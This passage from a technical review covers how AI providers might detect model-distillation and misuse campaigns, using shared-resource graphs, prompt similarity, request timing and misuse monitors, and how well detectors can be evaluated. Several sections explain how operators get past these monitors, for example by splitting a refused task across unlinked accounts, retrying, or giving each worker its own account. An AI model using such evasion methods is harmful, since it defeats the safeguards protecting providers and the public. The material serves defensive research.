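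Lu and Sen's proof shows where the extra evidence comes from. They follow paths between accounts, where each step either uses an edge or passes through a feature. Their formulas imply that the evidence in closed paths of k steps scales roughly as the relevant sum raised to the power k. For 20 steps, that gives 0.64²⁰ ≈ 0.0001 with edges only and 0.49²⁰ ≈ 0.0000006 with features only, but 1.13²⁰ ≈ 11.5 when paths can use both.

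A detector just above the threshold does better than guessing but may still misplace nearly half the accounts. Some methods also fail to make full use of the combined evidence. Duranthon and Zdeborová (2023), in *Optimal Inference in Contextual Stochastic Block Models*, found that graph neural networks, which combine each node's features with its neighbours', could be considerably less accurate than an algorithm they believe to be optimal. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) reports that well-tuned networks with more layers can come close to optimal accuracy.

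### When links and prompts point to different groups

The model assumes that links and prompts reflect the same two groups. A reseller's pool breaks this assumption, because shared cards may link all of its accounts while only some of them send a distiller's prompts.

Gong, Huang and Li (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Community Detection in Contextual Multi-Layer Stochastic Block Models*, calculated the cost of such mismatches. If a share m of accounts belongs to one group by links and the other by features, let ρ = 1 − 2m. The graph's contribution to the sum then falls from λ² to

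ρ⁴λ² / (1 − (1 − ρ⁴)λ²).

With 10% of accounts mismatched, the 0.64 in the example drops to 0.42. The sum is then 0.91, and detection is impossible. In this example, detection is possible only up to a mismatch of about 6%.

### A campaign is a small group

A campaign of 1,000 accounts among a million is far from an even split, and Gong and colleagues leave unequal groups for future work. Research on *planted dense subgraphs* fits this case better, because it deals with a small group of K accounts hidden in a random graph of N accounts. *Computational Lower Bounds for Community Detection on Random Graphs* (Hajek, Wu and Xu, 2014) covers the case where an edge is more likely between two accounts in the group than between any other pair by a fixed factor, such as two.

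In this model, the ordinary edge probability is N^(−α) and the group size is N^β, where N is the number of accounts. If β is below both α and 1/2 + α/4, no method can detect the group. If β is above 1/2 + α/4, counting all the edges in the graph is enough to detect it. If β is between α and 1/2 + α/4, a provider could find the group by checking every possible set of K accounts, but no fast algorithm exists if a widely held conjecture is true. For a million accounts and an edge probability of 0.1%, α is 0.5 and the boundaries are at group sizes of around 1,000 and 5,600 accounts, though the theory leaves out constant factors.

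The conjecture concerns *cliques*, groups in which every pair has an edge, hidden in a graph where every other pair has an edge with probability 1/2. According to Kadavankandy, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2016), in *The Power of Side-information in Subgraph Detection*, exhaustive search can find a hidden clique of more than about 2 log₂ n accounts in a graph of n accounts, but fast algorithms seem to need about √n. For a million accounts, those sizes are about 40 and 1,000. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), researchers have found no fast algorithm for cliques much smaller than √n despite decades of work.

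These limits matter when an operator keeps its accounts' links close to the ordinary rate. They don't protect a careless operator like the one in the earlier example, whose 1,000 accounts shared 200 addresses. There, a campaign pair was about 100 million times as likely as an unrelated pair to share five addresses.

Even the "easy" cases are easy only if the background is perfectly random. Suppose 20,000 of the million accounts have edges among themselves at a rate of 0.2%, twice the usual rate. They add about 200,000 edges to an expected 500 million. That is about nine times the standard deviation expected from chance, but only 0.04% of the total, and a provider's traffic surely changes by more than that from week to week.

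Detecting a group is also easier than listing all its members. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) shows that no method can exactly recover a group with a dense core and a very sparse fringe. A provider might therefore find the accounts that share several cards but miss those connected to them by only one link.

### Adding prompts to the search

Saad and Nosratinia (2018), in *Recovering a Single Community with Side Information*, studied a small hidden group whose members also have distinctive features. Almost complete recovery is possible, for very large graphs, if

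(K − 1) × G + 2 × F > 2 × ln(n / K).

G is the average evidence from checking whether one pair has an edge, and F is the average evidence from one account's features. Both measure evidence as the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the observation is inside the group than outside it. The right-hand side grows as the group becomes rarer.

Suppose a campaign has 1,000 of a million accounts, and that 0.7% of pairs of campaign accounts are joined by an edge, compared with 0.1% of other pairs. The right-hand side is then 13.8, and the graph contributes 7.6. If a campaign account's prompts are typically 55 times as likely to come from a campaign account as from an ordinary one, F is 4 and the prompts contribute 8. Neither contribution reaches 13.8 alone, but their sum is 15.6.

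A fast algorithm could also work in this example. *Belief propagation* repeatedly updates each account's score from its neighbours' scores. Saad and Nosratinia show that it succeeds if

K²(p − q)² / ((n − K)q) > 1 / (e × r),

where p and q are the edge probabilities inside and outside the group, and r is the average likelihood ratio of a member's features. The left side is 0.036. Without prompts r is 1, so the algorithm would need 0.37. With them r is at least 55 and it needs less than 0.007.

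The researchers also ran the algorithm on artificial graphs of 10,000 accounts with a hidden group of 100. Pairs of accounts within the group were ten times as likely to be connected as other pairs. Each account carried a label, which might represent a verdict based on its prompts, and the label was wrong at a set rate. The algorithm always selected 100 accounts, and the table shows how many of them were outside the group. The middle column shows the number expected from picking 100 labelled accounts at random.

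| Error rate of the labels | Graph alone | Labels alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 92 | 75 |
| 1% | 95 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 9 | 5 |

Combining structure and content gives better results in every row, but the result in the first row is still a poor basis for bans. The algorithm was also given the size of the group and both edge probabilities, which a provider would not have.

Kadavankandy and colleagues found that a few suspected members can be enough to remove belief propagation's barrier, even if some of the suspicions are wrong. Prompts could supply such suspicions without any confirmed campaign. *Vertex Nomination via Content and Context* (2012) provides some evidence from real data, using emails from Enron, where some executives and traders had allegedly committed fraud. Scores that combined who wrote to whom with the topics they discussed worked better than scores based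 on either alone.

### Scoring the total before looking at the accounts

Guo and colleagues, whose method credits distorted product ratings to the accounts that keep appearing when they occur, score each period before looking up who took part:

evidence = W − b.

W is the *Wasserstein distance* between the period's ratings and the product's usual ones, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. For example, moving six of 30 ratings from one star to five gives 6/30 × 4 = 0.8. The second term, b, is the average distance that chance alone would produce.

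The main test changed six of 30 ratings to five stars for each of 2,000 Amazon products. It kept these 12,000 fake ratings fixed and varied how many accounts had posted them.

| Fake reviews per account | Accounts | AUC of the distortion score | AUC of a simple review count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 0.562 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 1,500 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
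| 16 | 750 | 0.797 | 1.000 |

Reuse clearly helps, but counting each account's reviews worked far better, because the real reviewers hardly ever appeared more than once in the comparison. A count would be much less useful to an AI provider, which has many busy legitimate customers. A fairer test compared each fake account with an equally active account whose products nobody had manipulated. In that test, the count was no better than chance, while the distortion score had an AUC of 0.744.

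The combined test, in which the AUC rose from 0.750 to 0.874, used two kinds of planted account. Half changed ratings but didn't act in teams, while the other half acted in fixed teams of six but didn't change ratings. The distortion score could detect only the first kind and a score for repeated joint activity only the second, so adding the scores covered both. The test doesn't show that adding them would reveal a single campaign too faint for either score to detect alone.

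Ordinary change is a serious problem for this method. In unaltered later periods, the ratings already differed from the usual ones by 0.104 more than chance would explain, while the fake ratings added only 0.076 on average. Weak manipulation can even make ratings look more normal. In a stricter sample of products, changing three ratings per product gave an AUC of only 0.182, because it often moved the ratings closer to their historical pattern, while changing nine gave 0.838.

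Guo and colleagues ranked 1,500 planted accounts among about 1.68 million real ones. Finding half of the planted accounts required inspecting about 5,100 accounts. The study excludes one-off attacks and disposable identities.

### What would a distorted total be in an API log?

A provider could replace star ratings with the mix of topics, prompt lengths or output templates in each hour's requests. The Alibaba campaign sent about 27,000 requests an hour, which wouldn't stand out if a provider normally received 200,000 programming requests an hour and demand often swung by 20%. It might stand out in a smaller category, such as requests that use one unusual template and normally number 500 an hour.

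The provider could get the evidence for each window from the MMD test that Liu and colleagues built for prompts, then credit that evidence to the accounts that keep appearing. MMD² already averages zero when new and past traffic have the same mix, so it wouldn't need the correction b.

Suppose a campaign is active in one hour out of five, and those hours are recognisably distorted. If a campaign account appears in only one hour, it is hard to pick out, because 200,000 of every million ordinary accounts that appear in one hour would also land in a distorted one by chance. If it appears in eight separate hours, all of them distorted, only about three in a million equally active ordinary accounts would match it. Several prompts sent within the same hour count as one appearance.

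A campaign that never pauses is also hard to detect, because every account's requests then fall in distorted hours. In a simulation with equally active accounts, Guo and colleagues found an AUC of 0.926 when the campaign was active 80% of the time and 0.507 when it was always active. To detect a constant campaign, the provider would need slices of traffic where ordinary customers appear less often than the campaign does.

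### Joining, adding or confirming

The provider could combine both kinds of evidence in one graph by adding groups of similar prompts as nodes, alongside cards and addresses. Suppose a ring of ten accounts all use the same two cards and send prompts from the same three rare groups. FRAUDAR measures density as edges divided by nodes, so the ring's density is 20 / 12 = 1.7 with cards alone, 30 / 13 = 2.3 with prompts alone, and 50 / 15 = 3.3 with both. An ordinary team of 20 accounts with three shared addresses has a density of 2.6, so the ring is denser than the team only in the joint graph. But if the team also shares three prompt groups, its density rises to 4.6, which is higher than the ring's.

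Lu and Sen also treat features as nodes in their paths, which gives the joint graph some theoretical support. But their method mixes the two kinds of step in proportion to the strength of each signal, and a provider without confirmed campaigns doesn't know those strengths.

Adding separate scores is simpler. Guo and colleagues subtract each score's average, divide by its standard deviation and add the results. This requires no labels, but it gives a poor score as much weight as a good one.

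A third option is to use one signal to confirm the other, as BotMiner did with communication and suspicious activity. The provider might start with a cluster of similar prompts and check whether the accounts share cards, or start with linked accounts and read some of their prompts. Suppose two detectors each have the 80% recall and 1% false-positive rate of the earlier example, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to agree would raise precision from about 7% to about 86% but lower recall from 80% to 64%. This method would still miss a ring that neither detector flags, so the provider would need a joint graph or a combined score to find it.

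### Counting one fact twice

All these methods can go wrong if both signals have the same innocent cause. Deshpande and colleagues assume that an account's links and features are independent once its group is known. This assumption fails when a software product sends every customer's requests through one gateway with the same instructions, because the customers then share both an address and wording just by using the product.

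Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a campaign, and a shared address and shared wording are each 100 times as common among campaign accounts as among others. If the signals are independent, an account with both has about a 91% chance of belonging to a campaign. If the shared address always comes with shared wording, the second signal adds nothing and the chance is 9%. Overlap also makes one detector less useful for confirming the other's flags. If the other detector also flags half of the innocent accounts that the first one flags, the 86% precision falls to about 11%.

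Guo and colleagues fix the totals before looking at accounts, which avoids using the same account data both to define an anomaly and to find its participants. Each account still contributes to the total used to score it, but this didn't inflate their results. Leaving out each account's own review raised the AUC from 0.744 to 0.779. However, fixing the totals first can't remove a common cause, such as a product launch that distorts the totals and brings the same innocent customers back every hour.

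A provider could measure how often structural and content signals occur together among customers it has vetted. Suppose 1% of all pairs of these customers share wording, but half of the pairs that share an address do. If campaign accounts nearly always share wording, then shared wording on its own multiplies the odds that a pair belongs to a campaign by about 100, but only by about 2 once the provider has accounted for a shared address.

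## Which campaigns escape both kinds of evidence?

Shared resources and similar prompts can expose a campaign only if each account's requests come from one operator, which isn't true of a reseller's pool.

### One pool, many customers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the demand for resellers to regional restrictions and to official prices that students and individual researchers often can't afford. *Free tokens for sale*, by the login software company Okta, reports discounts of 70–90% on subscription prices and names fraudulent registration as one reason the market thrives. Many of a reseller's customers may therefore just want cheap access to a good model.

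Suppose a reseller has 20,000 accounts and forwards 400,000 requests a day, 20,000 of them for a distiller. If it picks an account at random for each request, every account sends about 20 requests a day, and on average one of them is the distiller's. If another customer, such as a student, sends 20 requests, those also go through about 20 different accounts. Links between the accounts therefore can't show which requests belong to the distiller.

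Finding the pool still helps a provider that reads prompts. If the provider handles 100 million requests a day, the distiller sends 0.02% of all traffic but 5% of the pool's, so its repetitive prompts are much easier to find inside the pool. The provider can also ban the whole pool for unauthorised reselling, though the distiller can then move to another reseller.

Some pools, such as those that relay requests from an AI company's own customers to Claude, carry no repetitive prompts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic found that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, or about 56 per account. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude's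 answers to such requests as training data. Khilar's shared-topic detector would probably miss a relay like this, because it caught none of the simulated campaigns built from real users' random prompts.

### Accounts that take turns

Whatever the prompts contain, software has to assign each request to an account. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, calls this software the *dispatcher* and looks for traces of it in the times when each request arrives and its answer ends. The method needs no prompts, addresses or payment records, so it could link accounts that share none of these.

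Many scripts run a fixed number of *workers*, processes that each send a request and wait for the full answer before sending the next. If eight workers share 40 accounts and are each busy 80% of the time, at most eight requests are in progress at once, and the number stays close to its average of 6.4. When one account falls idle, another soon becomes busy. SynchroTrap, which looks for simultaneous activity, would miss this pattern.

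Khilar measures turn-taking with the ratio

R = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances of the individual accounts.

If the accounts are independent, R is 1. If workers pick accounts at random, it is

R = (1 − p) / (1 − p / M),

where p is the share of time a worker is busy and M is the number of accounts. In the example, the total has a variance of 1.28, while the variances of the 40 accounts add up to 6.27, so R is about 0.2.

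Other dispatchers go through the list of accounts in a fixed order. Accounts close together on the list are often busy at the same time, and distant ones rarely are, so activity moves round the list like a wave. Khilar's *ring test* looks for this wave and does not require the order of the list. To estimate how strong a wave could arise by chance, it shifts each account's timeline by a random amount, which keeps the account's own pattern of activity but removes any link in timing to the others.

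### Did it work on real traffic?

Khilar first tested the method on a small language model with simulated customers. The harder test used three separate hours of records from Chutes, a public platform that runs AI models, each with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts. Khilar added 11 simulated pools to each hour and finalized the detectors before looking at the last two hours.

| Task | Result on the Chutes records |
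|---|---|
| Decide whether a given group shares a dispatcher | expected label for 10 of 11 simulated pools; at least 96% of random groups of real accounts not flagged |
| Find the rest of a pool from a fifth of its accounts | AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 within 20 minutes, for four kinds of dispatcher |
| Find a simulated ring with no known accounts | failed in all three hours |

The second result is the most useful because, if prompts or a shared card have exposed a few accounts, timing can help find the others before the operator replaces them. But an AUC of 0.95 means that, on average, 5% of unrelated accounts rank above a campaign account. That is 150 accounts out of 3,000 but 50,000 out of a million, so a large provider would need other evidence to narrow the list.

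The search without known accounts missed the simulated rings but found a real group. In one hour, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests. If the requests had gone to these accounts at random, their counts would typically have differed from the average by about 14. Khilar found a similar group of 56 accounts in another hour, but only after restricting the search to heavier users. The records don't show who runs these groups, and both may be legitimate.

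This kind of search needs records from a longer period as the number of accounts grows. It needed an hour of records to find the 46 accounts among about 3,000, so at the same proportion it would need about two weeks of records for a million. Khilar's estimate for a million accounts is about 34 hours, but that assumes the quieter traffic of the simulated tests. The search would also require the operator to keep using the same accounts throughout.

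### When timing reveals nothing

If each worker uses only its own account, the accounts' timing looks exactly like that of unrelated customers who each run one program. A relay that forwards independent users' requests through randomly chosen accounts can also look like a set of unrelated customers. Khilar proves that if a timing test flags such customers with probability α, it catches these campaigns with probability at most α. Moonshot's relay may have worked this way, though the published reports don't describe how it assigned requests to accounts.

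Keeping each worker to one account barely slows a campaign if the provider's usage limits are loose. In simulations with tight limits and eight workers, the best evasion method preserved 55–61% of the speed of a rotating pool. With 40 workers, it preserved 83–87%. Limiting how many requests a customer can run at once would therefore slow campaigns that use this kind of evasion, but only if the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same customer.

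Khilar also shows how timing and content can reinforce each other. Suppose a monitor scores each account's prompts, and its evidence grows as ε√v, where v is the number of requests and ε is the strength of the signal in each. If ε is 0.1 and the alarm goes off at 3, an account can send about 900 requests before triggering it. A campaign of a million requests then needs at least 1,112 accounts. If it has only 100 workers, they must move to new accounts at least 1,012 times in total. Each move can leave a trace, though a single trace is weak evidence. An operator with as many workers as accounts can avoid moving, and the reseller with 20,000 simultaneous accounts shows that some can do this.

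A provider can also test accounts it already suspects by adding a random delay of a fraction of a second to some answers and checking whether the next requests on other accounts arrive late too. Because the delays are random, the provider can calculate exactly how likely the result would be by chance. This test linked separate halves of several simulated pools, but irregular pauses in the operator's software can hide the effect.

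None of these tests shows what a pool is used for. A company that spread one queue of jobs over several accounts produced the same timing as a campaign. If there are ten such companies for every campaign, only one in 11 alarms is correct. Khilar therefore recommends starting from accounts that other evidence has linked to extraction, rather than accusing accounts because they share timing.

### One record, two explanations

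Some campaigns leave no evidence in the provider's data, so even a better test wouldn't find them. For example, an operator can split a forbidden task into three requests, each acceptable on its own, and send them from three accounts that the provider can't link. Three strangers could send the same requests for their own reasons. Unlike them, the operator combines the answers, but does so outside the provider's systems.

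Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, turn this into a proof. Let V be everything the provider can see, including the text, the timing, the accounts and the known links among them. A monitor's decision is D = f(V, U), where U stands for any random choices it makes. If

P(V | one operator) = P(V | strangers),

then

P(D = block | one operator) = P(D = block | strangers).

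A more capable monitor doesn't change this, because embeddings, summaries and risk scores are all computed from V and so have the same distribution in both cases.

The monitor can still stop some attacks by refusing requests, but it will refuse innocent people too. If an operator gets one attempt at each piece of a task, and the monitor can't tell the operator's request from innocent ones for the same piece, the lowest possible success rate is

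max(0, 1 − B / D),

where B is the expected number of innocent requests refused and D is now the number of innocent requests for the least requested piece.

Suppose a task has four pieces, and 50 innocent people ask for each one. A provider willing to refuse 1% of these 200 innocent requests can refuse two on average. Its best strategy is to pick one piece and refuse every request for it 4% of the time. The attack then succeeds 96% of the time, even if the provider knows what each request is for.

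The provider can do much better if innocent customers return under accounts it recognises while the operator uses new ones, because it can then refuse only newcomers. In the paper's most favourable case, this stopped all single-attempt attacks while refusing about 0.8% of innocent requests for the same pieces. When innocent customers also arrived under new identities, that share rose to 17.5%.

Retries remove most of this advantage. When the provider could refuse at most 1% of innocent requests, the operator's success rate in the favourable case rose from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with 16. Each refusal helps the operator learn which kinds of request get through, while the provider doesn't find out whether it refused an attacker or an innocent customer.

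### How much can better monitors achieve?

Sun and colleagues tested practical monitors on 91 programming tasks that commercial models refuse when given the whole task. They split each task into two to six requests and collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces. They allowed each monitor to refuse at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated requests. The table shows results for attacks with one attempt.

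| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Innocent requests for the same pieces refused |
|---|---|---|
| Best practical monitor within both limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Exact knowledge of each piece, one history for all customers | 0% | 22.3% |
| Exact knowledge of each piece, separate history for each identity | 100% | 0% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The second and third monitors interpret requests equally well, so the difference between them comes only from how they group requests. A single shared history mixes requests from unrelated users, and separate histories split up the operator's requests.

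A monitor that Brown and colleagues built to detect distributed hacking attacks did considerably better in a different test. It groups related conversations from different accounts and sends a group to a second model if several of its conversations look somewhat suspicious. With 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of innocent conversations. A monitor that checked each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. With ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor caught 81–87%, though with more false alarms.

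Sun and colleagues adapted the same design. It stopped no attacks at the setting that met their limits in calibration. The choice of innocent requests probably explains much of the difference between the two papers' results. Brown and colleagues used general programming and web tasks, few of which would resemble the attack, whereas Sun and colleagues deliberately matched theirs to the attack's pieces. Neither paper measures how many real customers ask for the same things as an attacker. The proof applies fully only if the provider can't tell the attacker from those customers, and real attackers often reuse payment cards, machines or wording, which can help the provider do so.

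### What would stronger identity checks change?

If each person could have only one verified account, the three requests in the earlier example would appear under one name. Their record would then differ from that of requests from three strangers, so the proof would not apply. Sun and colleagues also mention payment checks and credentials that verify customers without revealing who they are. All of these measures restrict access or add costs. Checking identity documents would also require honest customers to hand over private information and could exclude people without the right documents.

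An operator can get past even strict checks by recruiting other people to open accounts, and a verified reseller can still hide its customers. The provider could require resellers to pass on a stable identifier for each customer, but resellers that already break its rules are unlikely to comply.

A monitor could also miss an attack even when all of a person's requests are linked. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), using simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. The harmful users' histories included pieces of biology questions that safety-trained models refuse to answer directly. The monitor kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, and a second model judged them together. With the stronger of two judging models, this raised the AUC from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the weaker model,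 the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

A monitor that keeps the most suspicious prompts works better than one that keeps the most recent, because harmless prompts can't push the important ones out of its memory. Harmless prompts still made harmful users harder to distinguish and raised the false-positive rate for every monitor tested. Identity checks would therefore give a provider more evidence, but the provider would still make mistakes.

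### How few requests are enough?

Campaigns need very different numbers of requests:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million a day | over 3,500 | about 860 a day |
| Moonshot's relay | almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | about 56 in ten days |
| One task in the tests by Sun and colleagues | 2 to 6 | up to 6 | as few as 1 |

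Mass extraction has to reuse accounts. If an operator sends n requests through M accounts, at least one account must carry n / M or more of them. The Alibaba operation, which Internazionale dates to between May and July 2026, sent 151 million requests, and no operator could plausibly register a separate account for each. Reuse lets a provider compare the accounts' timing, wording and resources over many requests. This makes detection possible but doesn't guarantee it, because many honest customers are just as busy and, as Moonshot's relay shows, the prompts don't have to be repetitive.

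A dangerous task that takes six requests can be done without reusing accounts or other resources. If six unlinked accounts each send one request, there is no regular timing to measure, no dense group of shared resources and no account history in which suspicion could build up.

An operator who has to experiment first will leave more evidence. When six testers spent two months trying to get past Brown and colleagues' monitor, they reused variants of the same attacks across sessions and user names. As a result, the monitor also caught some ordinary jailbreak attempts. Sun and colleagues assume that innocent customers retry refused requests in the same way, so the provider has no such advantage in their theory. If innocent customers usually give up or ask about something else, repeated attempts could help reveal an attack.

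Identity checks are also weak against small tasks. If each person could have only one account, an operation the size of Alibaba's would need more than 3,500 people, while a six-request task would need at most six. A provider could instead require verification only for help with the most dangerous pieces. This would be practical for a laboratory procedure that few people ask about, but much less so for code that thousands of programmers need.

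## How can a detector be judged without labelled attacks, and whom does it wrongly accuse?

Sun and colleagues could count exactly how many attacks each monitor stopped because they had written the attacks themselves. A provider that runs a label-free detector on its own log gets only a list of suspicious accounts. It still has to find out whether those accounts belong to campaigns and how many campaigns the detector missed.

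### Labels that come back at the testing stage

Researchers who train a detector without attack labels usually still test it on labelled attacks. In *OCR-APT*, Aly, Mansour and Youssef (2025) trained a detector to look for long-running intrusions in a computer's audit logs, using only logs free of attacks. They report an average F1 of 0.96, but they needed labelled attack datasets to calculate it. A provider with no confirmed campaigns could train a detector this way if it had clean logs, but it could not test the detector the same way.

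Labels can also influence the detector itself. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, inspected the code of nine detectors of this kind. Four used the attack labels in the test data to choose which model version or threshold to report. When the researchers chose versions without those labels, a 0-to-1 score that combines precision with the share of attacks found fell by 0.16 to 0.33.

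One of the nine, ThreaTrace, had a reported precision of 0.938, although only seven of its 994 alarms were on items labelled as part of an attack. The scoring rule counted every labelled item within two steps of an alarm as detected, which gave 12,847 detections. In an account graph, two accounts that share an address are two steps apart. Under the same rule, an alarm about an innocent customer would count as catching every campaign account that had used the same VPN exit.

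A provider can estimate false alarms without examples of attacks. If it sets the threshold at the highest score among N accounts vetted as innocent, the chance that another innocent account exceeds it is 1 / (N + 1). With 100,000 vetted accounts, the provider should expect about 50 false alarms among five million others. This assumes that the vetted accounts resemble the rest, which is doubtful if the provider mostly vets large companies. The method also doesn't measure recall.

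### A simulated provider

In a simulation, the author knows which accounts are guilty. Lee trained a supervised detector on simulated logs. It classifies one session at a time, but its inputs include cross-account signals such as the number of accounts that share an address. Lee then tested the detector against three sets of labels.

The main measure was AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about the base rate, so AUPRC is much harder to inflate than AUC when attacks are rare.

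| Labels used for the test | Sessions labelled malicious | AUPRC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulation's own truth | 3.22% | 0.993 | 99.3% |
| Cases confirmed by investigators | 0.70% | 0.609 | 80.1% |
| Labels a safety team usually holds | 1.47% | 0.313 | 37.9% |

The detector is the same in every row. In the simulation, investigators eventually confirm only 10% of distillation sessions, after a median delay of about 90 days. The safety team's everyday labels include innocent accounts that its rules suspended and leave out attackers who finished before any rule caught them. A detector therefore scores worse when it correctly flags an unlabelled attacker. Even a detector that flagged every malicious session and nothing else would have a precision of only 22% by the investigators' labels, because those labels cover only 0.70 of the 3.22 percentage points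 that malicious sessions make up.

A provider that tests a new detector against its past bans could therefore reject a good one. But the 0.993 is probably too optimistic for real traffic. A simulation measures recall exactly, though only for the attackers it includes. The detector relied most on request volume, coverage of subject areas and shared infrastructure, all of which Lee had built into the simulated attackers' behaviour. Lee leaves open how circular this makes the result.

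The simulation also shows that a detector can rank attacks well and still never raise an alarm. When Lee had the detector choose the most probable explanation for each session, its F1 for distillation was 0.00, because "innocent" was nearly always the most probable. Lee then tried a rule that accepted "innocent" only at 95% probability and otherwise compared each kind of attack with its own threshold. This raised the F1 to 0.65. Lee set the thresholds using the flawed everyday labels, so even flawed labels can be useful.

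A simulation based on real data can still be inaccurate. *Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data* (2025) tested artificial graphs generated from the statistics of real ones. Every generation method it tested gave substantially biased estimates of the detectors' AUC.

### Planted outliers and the clues they leave

To test a detector, a provider can keep its real customers in the data and plant only the campaigns, as Khilar did with chat traffic. The provider knows which accounts it planted, and the false alarms come from real customers. But real campaigns may look different from the planted ones.

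The best evidence of this risk comes from general research on outliers in graphs. *BOND* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 unsupervised detectors on nine datasets, three with planted outliers and six with outliers that were already in the data. The detectors had no labels for choosing their settings, so *BOND* averaged each one's AUC over a range of settings. The table shows the best average for each dataset.

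| Dataset | Outliers | Best average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | planted | 0.87 |
| Flickr | planted | 0.85 |
| Cora | planted | 0.83 |
| Weibo | natural | 0.99 |
| Enron | natural | 0.81 |
| Books | natural | 0.62 |
| DGraph | natural | 0.61 |
| Disney | natural | 0.58 |
| Reddit | natural | 0.57 |

Weibo was easy because its outliers resembled planted ones. They were closely linked to each other and very different from their neighbours. On Reddit and DGraph, the outliers had much the same links and neighbours as everyone else. Supervised detectors did better there than unsupervised ones, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.79. The Enron result is less informative because that dataset has only five outliers.

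Even these figures overstate the detectors' performance, because the best detector for each dataset was chosen after testing. Radar, one of the two best on Weibo, averaged only 0.65 on Cora. A provider without labels wouldn't know which of the 14 to use.

Another problem with the planted results is that both of the usual kinds of outlier leave obvious clues, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Unsupervised Graph Outlier Detection*. To make the first kind, researchers link 15 random nodes to each other. To make the second, they replace a node's attributes (a list of numbers) with those of the most different of 50 random nodes.

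In the three citation networks they tested, nodes average fewer than three links, so the number of links is enough to expose a member of a 15-node group. The second clue comes from the formula for distance. The squared distance between two lists s and t is

|s|² − 2|s||t| cos α + |t|²,

where |s| is the length of s as a vector and α is the angle between the two. The most distant of 50 candidates therefore tends to be a long one, and the planted node ends up with unusually large numbers.

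Huang and colleagues built a detector that only adds these two clues together. It had an AUC of 0.89 on Cora and 0.94 on Citeseer, higher than all five neural networks they compared it with. On the other two planted datasets, it came within 0.02 of the best network. *Generalist Graph Anomaly Detection via Prototype-Based Distillation* (2026) still uses the same method to plant outliers in six datasets, again with 50 candidates.

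Perosino, Di Chiara and Seba (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Resampling for Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, show how such clues can make a useless technique look useful. They gave supervised detectors 20 labelled anomalies and tested whether adding copies of those 20 with random noise would help. The copies gave no reliable average gain on eight datasets with natural anomalies, but raised AUPRC by up to 5.2 points out of 100 on nine datasets with planted anomalies.

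They then weakened the clue by choosing each replacement from fewer candidates. For nodes with replaced attributes, the gain for two tree-based detectors fell from 6.6 and 10.4 points with 50 candidates to nothing with one candidate. But removing the clue also made most of the planted nodes impossible to find. On three of the graphs, three detectors had AUPRCs between 11.5 and 23.5, which fell to 2.6, about the same as guessing, under a recipe that left no clue.

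A provider could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it plants 1,000 accounts that each use 20 addresses, while most customers use two. Counting each account's addresses would expose the campaign, but the provider might credit a sophisticated graph detector for finding it. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, checks for this problem. Its designers trained a classifier on incidental features, such as session length and the number of actions, and confirmed that it could not pick out any type of attack. They also built five detectors that used 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the same signal, and confirmed that the benchmark ranked them correctly.

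### Five million accounts

Suppose a detector passes such tests with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and the provider has five million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to campaigns. The detector would flag 4,500 campaign accounts and 49,950 others, so its precision would be about 8%.

The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half of the flagged accounts to be guilty, and to about nine in a million for 99% of them to be guilty. A test on 10,000 innocent accounts can't confirm the lower rate, because a detector with five times that rate would usually raise no false alarms.

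A stricter threshold also lowers recall. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026) measured this for a system that screens blockchain addresses for financial crime. On the Base blockchain, the system caught 98% of known cases when it could flag 1% of all addresses, 85% at 0.1%, and 37% at 0.01%. On Ethereum, recall at the strictest setting was 67%, so the loss varies considerably even for the same system.

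### Checking what the detector flagged

Staff can inspect a random sample of flagged accounts, as Facebook did for SynchroTrap. This measures precision on real cases if staff can tell guilty accounts from innocent ones. If all 300 accounts in a sample are guilty, the provider can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of flagged accounts are innocent. But if the 300 accounts come from only three groups, the sample is closer to three independent observations than to 300, so it doesn't justify that confidence.

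Outside confirmation, such as a police investigation or another platform's takedown, doesn't depend on the provider's own judgement, but it usually covers only some of the guilty. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) tested a label-free detector on two real frauds at Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing company. The detector flags a merchant or driver if far more of their customers than usual show a weak warning sign, such as a tampered phone.

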